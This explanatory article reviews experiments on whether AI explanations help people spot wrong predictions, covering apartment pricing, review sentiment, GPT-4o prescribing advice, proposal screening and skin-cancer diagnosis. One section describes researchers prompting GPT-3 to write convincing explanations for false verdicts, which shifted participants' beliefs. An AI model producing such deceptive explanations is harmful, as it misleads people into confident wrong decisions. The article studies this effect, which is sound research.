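Adding an explanation to a machine-learning prediction has usually changed people's accuracy very little, and in some of the best-known experiments it made them more likely to follow wrong predictions. The agents in the simulator studies followed rules that researchers had written, so the researchers could write the explanations too. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past data, and even its developers may not know why it gave a particular answer. Computer scientists developed ways to extract explanations from such models, and by 2018 they were running experiments with large groups of online workers to test whether those explanations helped.

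### Four ways to explain one prediction

Suppose a model predicts that a four-year-old car with 40,000 miles on it will sell for $16,000. Before chatbots, researchers tested several kinds of explanation, and the main ones would each present this prediction differently.

| Kind of explanation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words or image regions | Highlighting on "one owner" and "full service history" in the advertisement, or a colored patch over the clean bodywork in the photograph |
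| Weights on input features | Average car: $13,000. Low age: +$2,500. Low mileage: +$1,000. Dented door: −$500 |
| Similar past cases | Three cars of the same model, with about the same age and mileage, that sold for $15,400, $16,200 and $16,500 |
| A model simple enough to read | $24,000, minus $1,500 for each year of age and $50 for each 1,000 miles |

Highlights and weights are feature-based explanations, and similar cases are example-based. With a complex model, highlights and weights often come from a second program that varies the inputs, records how the prediction changes, and assigns the most importance to the features that changed it most. The result is approximate and can misdescribe the model. The formula in the last row is the model itself, so it needs no approximation.

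If the car has flood damage and the model has no data on floods, none of these explanations will include the damage. A buyer who doesn't know about it will find a plausible reason to accept the price in every row. Knowing about the damage is enough to reject the price without an explanation.

### A readable model that hid its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers to test models that people could read in full. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature.

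The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw predictions from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and for each version, one group also saw the formula. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

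Participants practiced on 10 apartments, learning the real price after each one, and then estimated the prices of 12 more. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the three bathrooms added $1.05 million and made the predicted price much too high.

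People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which suggests they understood it. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions exactly. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could read a formula stayed closer to the model's wrong prediction than people who could not. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups moved about equally far from the prediction, but those with the formula made larger errors about the real price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people who had one. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, closely replicated these results.

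The formula contained the information participants needed to find the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that its details distracted people from the odd layout, and their last two experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning there would be a model. Those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than people who saw one in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't.

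These experiments measured how far participants' estimates were from a predicted price, not whether participants accepted or rejected the prediction, so they don't show how often people detected errors. Each participant saw only two apartments designed to expose a large mistake, always at the end. The experiments are strong evidence that reading the formula did not help people correct this mistake, but weaker evidence about other mistakes.

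### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Earlier experiments had reported that explanations improved decisions on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people making the final decision with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with explained advice 75 percent. In such a study, an explanation would raise people's accuracy even if it only persuaded them to agree with the AI more often.

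Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words supporting the AI's answer, sometimes with other highlights supporting the opposite answer. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments. Because poor explanations could have caused any failure, one of the researchers also chose some of the highlights by hand.

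With the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone and 89 percent of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was also better than the AI did alone. When the reasons for the AI's answer were also highlighted, they were right 88 percent of the time. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence figure did in any of the three tasks.

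Although the overall change was small, explaining the AI's answers to beer reviews and logic questions tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone could correctly judge the reviews the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

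The hand-picked highlights did not improve accuracy either, though people liked them. One version highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure and for only one when it was confident. With the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants found the AI's help useful with this version, compared with 57 percent when they saw only the AI's confidence. This version made people agree less with the AI's uncertain recommendations, but it did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

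The confidence figure was hard to improve on because it already showed people which recommendations were more likely to be wrong. In each review task, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, an error rate of about 28 percent, compared with 4 percent for the more confident ones. Few participants reported using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. Of 409 written descriptions of how people had used the AI, 17 mentioned doing so, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to skim the text.

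*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result from an experiment where each question had two possible answers. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but explanations added no benefit. Highlighting may persuade people less than prose does. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), written reasons from a language model made people accept more wrong advice, while highlights did not. Both slowed people down without making them more accurate.

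### Explanations that provoke overrides

Explanations can also make people reject more advice. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to decide from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer and highlighted words in the text. For some participants the highlighted words were relevant to the job, and for others they revealed the person's gender.

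Highlighting gendered words led people to override an AI's recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, such as labeling a woman a teacher. Highlighting job-related words made the same AI look reasonable and led people to leave stereotypical errors in place. The choice of highlighted words shifted people's response bias but didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

The extra overrides could still make decisions fairer overall by offsetting a tendency to label too many women as teachers. But a person who rejects a recommendation because it seems to depend on gender may reject a correct one, since a woman whose biography contains "she" may be a teacher. These overrides would also correct a biased system only if the explanation revealed the bias. A model can pick up gender from less obvious words, and highlighting those might reassure people instead.

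### What the meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. They suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task and how to divide it between people and machines.

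These experiments test explanations partly indirectly, because they also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 articles and compares explained with unexplained advice in classification tasks. Across the 7,706 participants in that comparison, the average gain from explanations was small. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still.

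Haag also found no significant difference between feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. For the car above, a counterfactual might be that the predicted price would fall below $15,000 if the car had done 65,000 miles. Designers therefore have little reason to expect that changing the format alone will solve the problem, although the result doesn't show that the three are equally useful for every task.

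The newest meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is more favorable to explanations. AI agents searched for papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them, all on generative AI. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

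The gain over people working alone is also a poor guide to error detection, since people can improve their results by accepting more output from a better AI. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using generative AI with whichever of the two did better alone, the combination again did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations. The positive association they report for explanations is based on the easier comparison, with people working alone.

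None of these meta-analyses separates right advice from wrong, so an average effect near zero could hide the opposite effects that Bansal and colleagues found. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. The interventions, not all of which were explanations, improved it in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. These counts don't measure the size of the effect, but they show no sign of a dependable benefit.

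### Does seeming transparent lead people astray?

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 article by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in *Decision Support Systems*, proposes that explanations have two opposing effects on people's judgment. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI advised them, and about half also saw how much weight each feature of the car carried in its recommendation. The model was normally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong.

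After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Explanations made it seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and responsible, and those who gave higher ratings on either of these measures more often abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong advice. Among people with similar opinions on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency encourages people to evaluate advice carefully but also to defer to it, and that the second effect was stronger in their experiment.

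The evidence that explanations themselves caused more mistakes is weak. The correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but did not assign trust or a sense of responsibility. Participants rated both after the task, so those who had often switched to the AI's answer may have rated the AI as more competent because they had switched.

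The protective effect of transparency is also uncertain, because it appears only after statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more wrong switches. Ratings of transparency and competence were so closely related (r = 0.77) that their effects are hard to separate.

Overall, perceived transparency was associated with more switching to the advice, by almost the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. This seems to reflect more willingness to change answers rather than less ability to judge them. Participants averaged 1.0 wrong switches and 0.6 right ones, so the advice reduced their correct decisions by about 0.4 out of 12.

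### Were the tests fair to explanations?

Some researchers think these experiments underestimate what explanations can do because participants had no way to check the advice. Jessica Hullman and colleagues object that in some experiments even an ideal reasoner could not have identified the right answer, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right.

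Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination of person and AI tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). This fits the idea that people need to learn when an explanation signals a mistake, but only 24 results came from conditions with both, and none of the studies varied only the feedback.

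The objection applies well to the used-car experiment, because someone who doesn't know what cars cost can't tell whether the weights are sensible. Participants rated the task's difficulty at 5.8 out of 7 and received no feedback. The objection applies less well to Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, in which participants could read every review in full, learned after each answer whether they were right, and could usually judge the reviews correctly without help. In the apartment experiments, participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and people without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment better than people with one. Participants with a model therefore had some means of checking its prediction, but seeing the formula did not lead them to use it.

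Participants may also have had too little at stake to check carefully. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee, $2.50 in the first two experiments, so people lost no money if they ignored the unusual apartment. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each review judged correctly and a bonus for exceeding 90 percent accuracy. Following the AI on every review would have earned $2.10 for accuracy, and correcting four of its eight mistakes would have raised this to $2.80. The difference was sizable given average earnings of $3.35, yet explanations still tended to increase acceptance of wrong recommendations about beer reviews.

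A 70-cent bonus is a much weaker incentive than a doctor's responsibility for a patient. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026) concludes that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. Low stakes limit how far the results apply to professional work, but they do not explain why explanations failed to help people with a financial incentive catch more errors.

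Accepting more advice can also be sensible when the AI is usually better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 analysis with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so the two together were more accurate than either alone. An explanation that simply persuaded people to agree with the AI would improve accuracy on the hotel reviews but could reduce it on the birds.

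This may account for many of the early successes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the same doubt about studies in which explanations improved accuracy, since people might have trusted the AI blindly rather than made better decisions. But this can't account for Bansal and colleagues' results, because their AI wasn't enough better than the participants to justify following it every time. In the used-car experiment, the AI was no better than a coin toss, although participants didn't know this and could reasonably have expected more from it.

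This defense fits the apartment experiments least well. Following the model more closely would have been sensible on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants, but the readable two-feature formula did not lead people to do so. People who could read a formula did stay closer to the model's prediction on the three-bathroom apartment, where it was badly wrong.

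## Do written explanations from language models make wrong advice more convincing?

Written explanations from language models have made wrong advice more convincing in several experiments, and in the most detailed of these they made right advice more convincing as well. A language model can usually write a fluent argument for whichever answer it has given, whereas a highlighted word or a weight leaves the reader to work out why a feature matters. Chen, Li and colleagues compared the two formats and found that only written reasons increased acceptance of wrong advice, which suggests that this difference matters.

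### Prescribing with a model's advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each (3,855 decisions). Every case described a patient and asked which of five medicines to prescribe. The cases came from a bank of 817 exam questions with one correct answer each. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, which answered 73.4 percent of the bank correctly. On ten earlier questions from the same bank, the students got 61.7 percent right without help.

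The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. Two groups saw a single recommendation, and two saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each. Within each pair, one group also read an explanation. In one case, a 68-year-old man had survived a heart attack and had very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The model gave atorvastatin a probability of 70 percent and fenofibrate 30 percent. The explanation covered his test results and fenofibrate's particular effectiveness against high triglycerides, but gave reasons to use drugs like atorvastatin first.

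Before seeing the advice, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then predicted how much more concentrated their points would become once they had the advice. Finally, they read the advice and divided the points again. "Accuracy" in this experiment is the average probability that students gave to the right drug, not the share of patients who would have received it.

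The payment rule was designed so that students earned the most on average by reporting their honest probabilities. For each set of answers, a student earned 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences between the student's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right drug and 0 for the others). Someone who is 60 percent sure of one drug and 40 percent sure of another earns 1.52 yuan on average by reporting those probabilities, but only 1.20 by reporting 100 percent for the first. Average earnings for the hour-long session were about five times the local hourly minimum wage, and better final answers also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The stakes were therefore higher than in most of the online experiments, though still far lower than for a real prescription.

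| Average probability given to the right drug | Advice right | Advice wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation, without → with explanation | 89.0% → 95.6% | 10.4% → 7.3% | 68.1% → 72.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, without → with explanation | 85.7% → 91.7% | 18.2% → 11.6% | 67.7% → 70.4% |
| Both formats, without → with explanation | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 67.9% → 71.2% |

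Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was right in 73 percent of cases, the net gain was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 44 percent of the time. But this calculation gives equal weight to points gained on right advice and points lost on wrong advice. If a lost point mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a gained one, the explanations would do net harm.

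Students who put all their points on the model's first choice would have scored 100 percent when it was right, zero when it was wrong, and about 73 percent overall. Explanations moved students closer to this pattern, raising their scores when the model was right and lowering them when it was wrong. Even with explanations, students scored slightly lower overall than they would have by copying the model.

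Explanations made the students readier to abandon their first answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When a student had first favored the right drug and the model recommended a wrong one, the final probability the student gave the right drug averaged 35.7 percent without an explanation and 21.3 percent with one. When the student had first favored a wrong drug and the model was right, the explanation raised that average from 74.6 to 88.4 percent. Schemmer and colleagues use these two situations to measure reliance, and here the explanation lowered the probability in the first about as much as it raised it in the second.

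The group averages also imply that students had first favored the right drug about three times in ten when the model was wrong, compared with about six in ten when it was right. The model tended to fail on questions the students also found hard, so they could have caught relatively few of its errors from their own knowledge.

### Are explanations equally persuasive when they are wrong?

Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a model of how people should combine their own opinion with advice. Suppose the AI is right with probability μ and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the other four drugs. A consistent reasoner would then update the odds on the recommended drug like this:

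odds after advice = odds before advice × μ ÷ [(1 − μ)/4]

When μ is 73 percent, the advice multiplies the odds by about 10.8. A student who first gave the recommended drug a 30 percent chance of being right should end at about 82 percent. Khanna and colleagues propose that an explanation multiplies the odds again, by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly the reader responds to it. The language model writes its explanation from the description of the patient, without seeing the correct answer. If its explanations seem equally good on average whether the answer is right or wrong, they push readers as hard towards wrong answers as towards right ones.

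The researchers also used the first formula in reverse to calculate how accurate a student seemed to think the AI was. By that formula, a student whose confidence in the recommended drug rose from 30 to 85 percent would be treating the AI as about 77 percent accurate, though the paper gives 85 percent for this example. Without explanations, students updated as if the AI were 83.9 percent accurate when it was right and 75.8 percent accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88.2 and 79.2 percent. The paper emphasizes that 88.2 percent is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, but explanations added only 4.3 of those points. The instructions also told students only that the AI was more than 70 percent accurate, so a student could reasonably have assumed 80 percent.

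The main assumption, that right and wrong explanations were equally persuasive, fits the results but is untested, because nobody rated the explanations for quality. Even if they were equally fluent, the wrong ones might be easier to fault, since an argument for the wrong drug may have to misstate a fact or ignore a symptom, and a student who knew the pharmacology could notice. The results show only that students did not notice such flaws often enough to offset the explanations' persuasive effect.

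Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased the size of belief changes more when the advice was wrong. This inference is weak because people change their minds more when advice contradicts them, and wrong advice contradicted these students more often. The same pattern could appear whether students were good at spotting errors or couldn't spot them at all. The changes in accuracy are better evidence, and they seem to reflect mainly a greater tendency to agree with the advice.

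Explanations also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty by adding the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even spread and 1 for complete confidence in one drug. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised the average from 0.84 to 0.89. A doctor who is that sure of the wrong drug has little reason to order a test or ask a colleague.

### Why probabilities did not cancel the effect

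When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to protect students, because marking a recommendation as 70 percent likely makes it clear that it may be wrong. They suggest that a probability alone leaves readers in doubt, and that a convincing argument then persuades them to favor the leading option. In the example above, a student who saw only the numbers might have considered fenofibrate seriously, but the explanation gave a reason to put it second.

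The data do not establish that the harm was larger, because the 3.5-point difference is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The contrast was bigger in the measure of how accurate students seemed to think the AI was, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Without explanations, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug 18.2 percent of the time when the first choice was wrong, compared with 10.4 percent for students who saw a single recommendation. Explanations cut both figures by about a third, so accuracy fell by more percentage points among students who saw probabilities. One reason these students started higher may be that the probability format named a second drug, which could sometimes have been the right one.

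Probabilities still helped when the advice was wrong. Even with an explanation, students who saw them gave the right drug 11.6 percent of the time, more often than either group that saw a single recommendation. The single recommendation with an explanation produced the highest accuracy overall but the lowest when the advice was wrong, so a hospital that chose among the four designs by average accuracy would pick the worst one for catching errors.

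### Screening proposals for a health challenge

Exam questions have a known answer, but people also ask language models to help with judgments on which experts disagree. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied one such task with MIT Solve, an organization that runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They recruited 72 experts (people connected with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 real proposals for improving access to health care should advance to the next round.

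Screeners judged proposals against a standard list of criteria. Some were objective, meaning the facts in a proposal could settle them, while others required an opinion about its quality. The researchers compared three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4 that listed any failed criteria, and the same kind of verdict with a written rationale. Each screener reviewed randomly chosen proposals under two of the three conditions.

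Screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without written rationales, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without AI help. Rationales made no significant difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective grounds. But when it recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Experts and other screeners responded similarly.

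This pattern makes sense if people more readily accept arguments they have no firm way to check. A screener can check whether an application meets a factual requirement but can't settle from the application whether an idea is original enough, so a confident paragraph saying that it isn't may be the most definite judgment on the screen. But following the AI more often on a matter of opinion is not necessarily a mistake, since a rationale can point out a weakness that the screener agrees is serious.

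Mouse activity suggests that some screeners checked the AI's recommendations. Those who clicked more when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially when it gave a rationale. Clicking may have led them to evidence against the recommendation, or they may have already disagreed and looked for support. Lane and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

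A later version of the work, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. People who saw the AI's verdict, with or without a written rationale, made better decisions than people without AI help. Adding the rationale made people follow the verdict more often but did not further improve their decisions. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that rationales may lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

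Reports on the newest version are less favorable to rationales. Heather Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that only verdicts without rationales improved decisions, and that rationales substantially increased the number of proposals that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, adds that screeners advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. The versions differ on whether a verdict with a rationale is better than no AI at all, but neither showed a benefit from adding the rationale to the verdict.

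Fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful rejections would reflect a stricter standard rather than better judgment. That change is probably bad in a first round of screening, because a weak proposal that gets through only requires another review, while a good one that is rejected gets no second look. A bank screening payments for fraud might prefer the stricter standard, because a person can still investigate a harmless payment that the system has flagged.

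### Explanations written for the wrong answer

In these experiments, the errors by GPT-4o and GPT-4 were unintended and came from cases that were difficult for the models. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) instead chose the verdict and had a model argue for it. They had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, complete "This is FALSE because…" for true headlines and explain why false headlines were true. They produced honest explanations in the same way. After filtering out weaker attempts, they had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

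The experiment had 589 online participants, who judged either headlines or trivia statements. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change the rating. One group saw only a true-or-false label, while the other also saw an explanation. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive in both groups, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding an explanation to a wrong label.

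The wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7. Participants who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a wrong label, but the added effect of explanations was no larger for them than for others. Training people to be warier of AI in general might therefore weaken the influence of wrong labels without removing the added effect of explanations.

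Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by about 0.4 points for true headlines and 0.3 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison in advance. It also does not show that false arguments are inherently more persuasive, because people whose first rating is roughly right have much more room to move away from the truth than towards it. The same limitation affects the belief changes that Khanna and colleagues measured.

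Some participants seem to have noticed bad reasoning. The researchers classified an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict, and as invalid otherwise. When the AI called a false headline true, invalid explanations produced belief ratings about 0.35 points lower than valid ones. When it called a true headline false, the difference was not significant. However, checking the logic can't reveal that a valid argument starts from an invented fact.

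### Natural errors and deliberate ones

Studies that use a model's natural errors show what happens when people use that model on a particular set of cases, including how often it is wrong. But these errors tend to occur on hard cases, where people know least, so the poor results on wrong advice reflect both the explanation and the difficulty of the case. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between people with and without explanations, but the size of the effect may not carry over to easier cases.

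Using deliberate errors lets researchers pair the same headline with right and wrong advice, which removes most of that problem but makes the errors less realistic. Danry and colleagues selected explanations for quality, much as someone running a disinformation campaign would, whereas a model's explanation of an unintended mistake may contain hedges or contradictions that warn readers. Their results are therefore more informative about deception than about everyday mistakes. Studies using each method found that explanations made wrong advice more convincing, so it is unlikely that either the difficulty of the cases or the selection of the text is solely responsible.

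None of these experiments varies the accuracy of the explanation separately from the accuracy of the advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) did so in a radiology trial and found that correct explanations of wrong advice also misled people. An explanation can describe a patient's test results accurately and still recommend the wrong drug. Requiring every statement in an explanation to be true would therefore not be enough to prevent the harm.

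The benchmark for correct advice also matters. Khanna and colleagues used an exam question, so they could mark every recommendation right or wrong. In the screening experiment, a "wrong" rejection was one that experts would not have made, and other experts might have agreed with the AI. The estimates of decision quality are therefore less certain than the finding that rationales increased compliance, which needs no benchmark. The exam was less realistic, though, because real patients do not come with five options of which exactly one is correct. Its participants were also students, although DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations could do more harm than good in a dermatology trial that included practicing doctors.

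### Should a system explain itself only some of the time?

Khanna and colleagues present their results as a challenge to regulators, especially to the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the people or organizations using them, such as hospitals) to understand their output and "use it appropriately". Khanna and colleagues treat this as a mandate to explain every recommendation, but the sentence they quote only sets a goal for deployers. An explanation that led them to follow more wrong output would serve that goal poorly. The evidence is therefore more an objection to one way of complying with Article 13 than to the article itself.

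They propose explaining recommendations only when an explanation is likely to help. Because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, they suggest two other ways to decide when to explain. One version would explain only recommendations in which the AI is more than 85 percent confident. The other would give explanations only to doctors with below-average diagnostic accuracy, since explanations corrected many of their mistakes, and not to stronger doctors, who had more correct judgments to lose.

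The paper estimates that these policies raise accuracy by 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points for always explaining. But the two larger figures apply only to the cases in which the system gives an explanation, about half of the total. The table averages the gains over all cases.

| Policy | Share of cases explained | Gain per explained case | Gain over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | 100% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
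| Explain only when the AI is more than 85% confident | 52% | 4.4 points | About 2.3 points |
| Explain only to the less accurate half of users | 50% | 4.7 points | About 2.3 points |

By this calculation, always explaining gives the highest average accuracy. The estimates imply that explanations also raised accuracy by about two points in the cases where the selective policies would withhold them. The paper's upper limit contains a related mistake. It gives a gain of 6.3 points for an ideal policy that explains only correct recommendations, but those make up 73 percent of cases, so the overall gain would be about 4.6 points. Always explaining would then achieve roughly 70 percent of the possible benefit, rather than the 52 percent the paper reports.

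The financial estimate is also wrong. Khanna and colleagues assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, and value universal explanations at $1.82 billion. Multiplying their own figures gives about $181.5 billion. Neither number is a sound basis for policy, because the calculation treats a small rise in the probability that students assigned to the right drug as an equal drop in the error rate of hospitals worldwide.

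Selective explanation could still be better if mistakes caused by wrong advice are worse than missed chances to benefit from right advice. On the paper's estimates, either selective policy would be better than universal explanation if a point lost on wrong advice mattered more than about twice as much as a point gained on right advice. That is surely true of some medical decisions. But the estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of 2.1 points on the 4.7-point gain for less accurate users.

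The model's confidence also did little to identify its mistakes. GPT-4o was right in 74.4 percent of the cases in which it was more than 85 percent confident, compared with 73.4 percent overall. Showing explanations only in those cases would have withheld about half of them and left nearly the same proportion of errors among the rest. This approach would work better with a model whose confidence rose and fell with its accuracy.

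Students in the experiment saw an explanation with every recommendation or with none, so nobody used a selective system. Khanna and colleagues calculated the policies' effects from those groups. Doctors using a selective system would notice that some recommendations came without an explanation. If they learned that the system gave explanations only when its confidence was high, they might trust those explanations more and examine unexplained advice more carefully, or they might start ignoring unexplained advice altogether.

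Khanna and colleagues expect better language models to make the problem worse, because their explanations will be more persuasive for both right and wrong answers. But greater accuracy would increase the average benefit of explanations. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, and the effect of explanations on right advice and their effect on wrong advice both stayed the same, explanations would add about 5.7 points on average instead of 3.3. The model would make fewer errors, but people would be no better at catching them, and probably worse if the remaining errors were in the hardest cases. Khanna and colleagues also propose that regulators require developers to show in randomized trials that explanations improve decisions in the setting where people will use them. This proposal doesn't depend on their estimates, and the trials could report results for right and wrong advice separately.

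## Does expertise protect people from a wrong but plausible explanation?

Expertise probably gives some protection, but the trials don't show how much. In the largest comparison, written explanations made lay people more dependent on an AI's diagnosis, while wrong advice barely changed doctors' accuracy. But the doctors got few cases right on their own, so wrong advice had little room to lower their accuracy, and they also didn't follow much of the right advice. In Khanna and colleagues' study of medical students, accuracy fell most among the more competent students when the explained advice was wrong.

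### Lay people judging moles

The comparison comes from the dermatology trial that DHInsights reported on. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's two main experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They did this both with and without help from an AI classifier. The researchers chose the photographs so that, for every participant, the AI got ten right and two wrong, which was close to its usual accuracy.

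All participants saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the other three also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, AI right (10 photographs) | Change in accuracy, AI wrong (2 photographs) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
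| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

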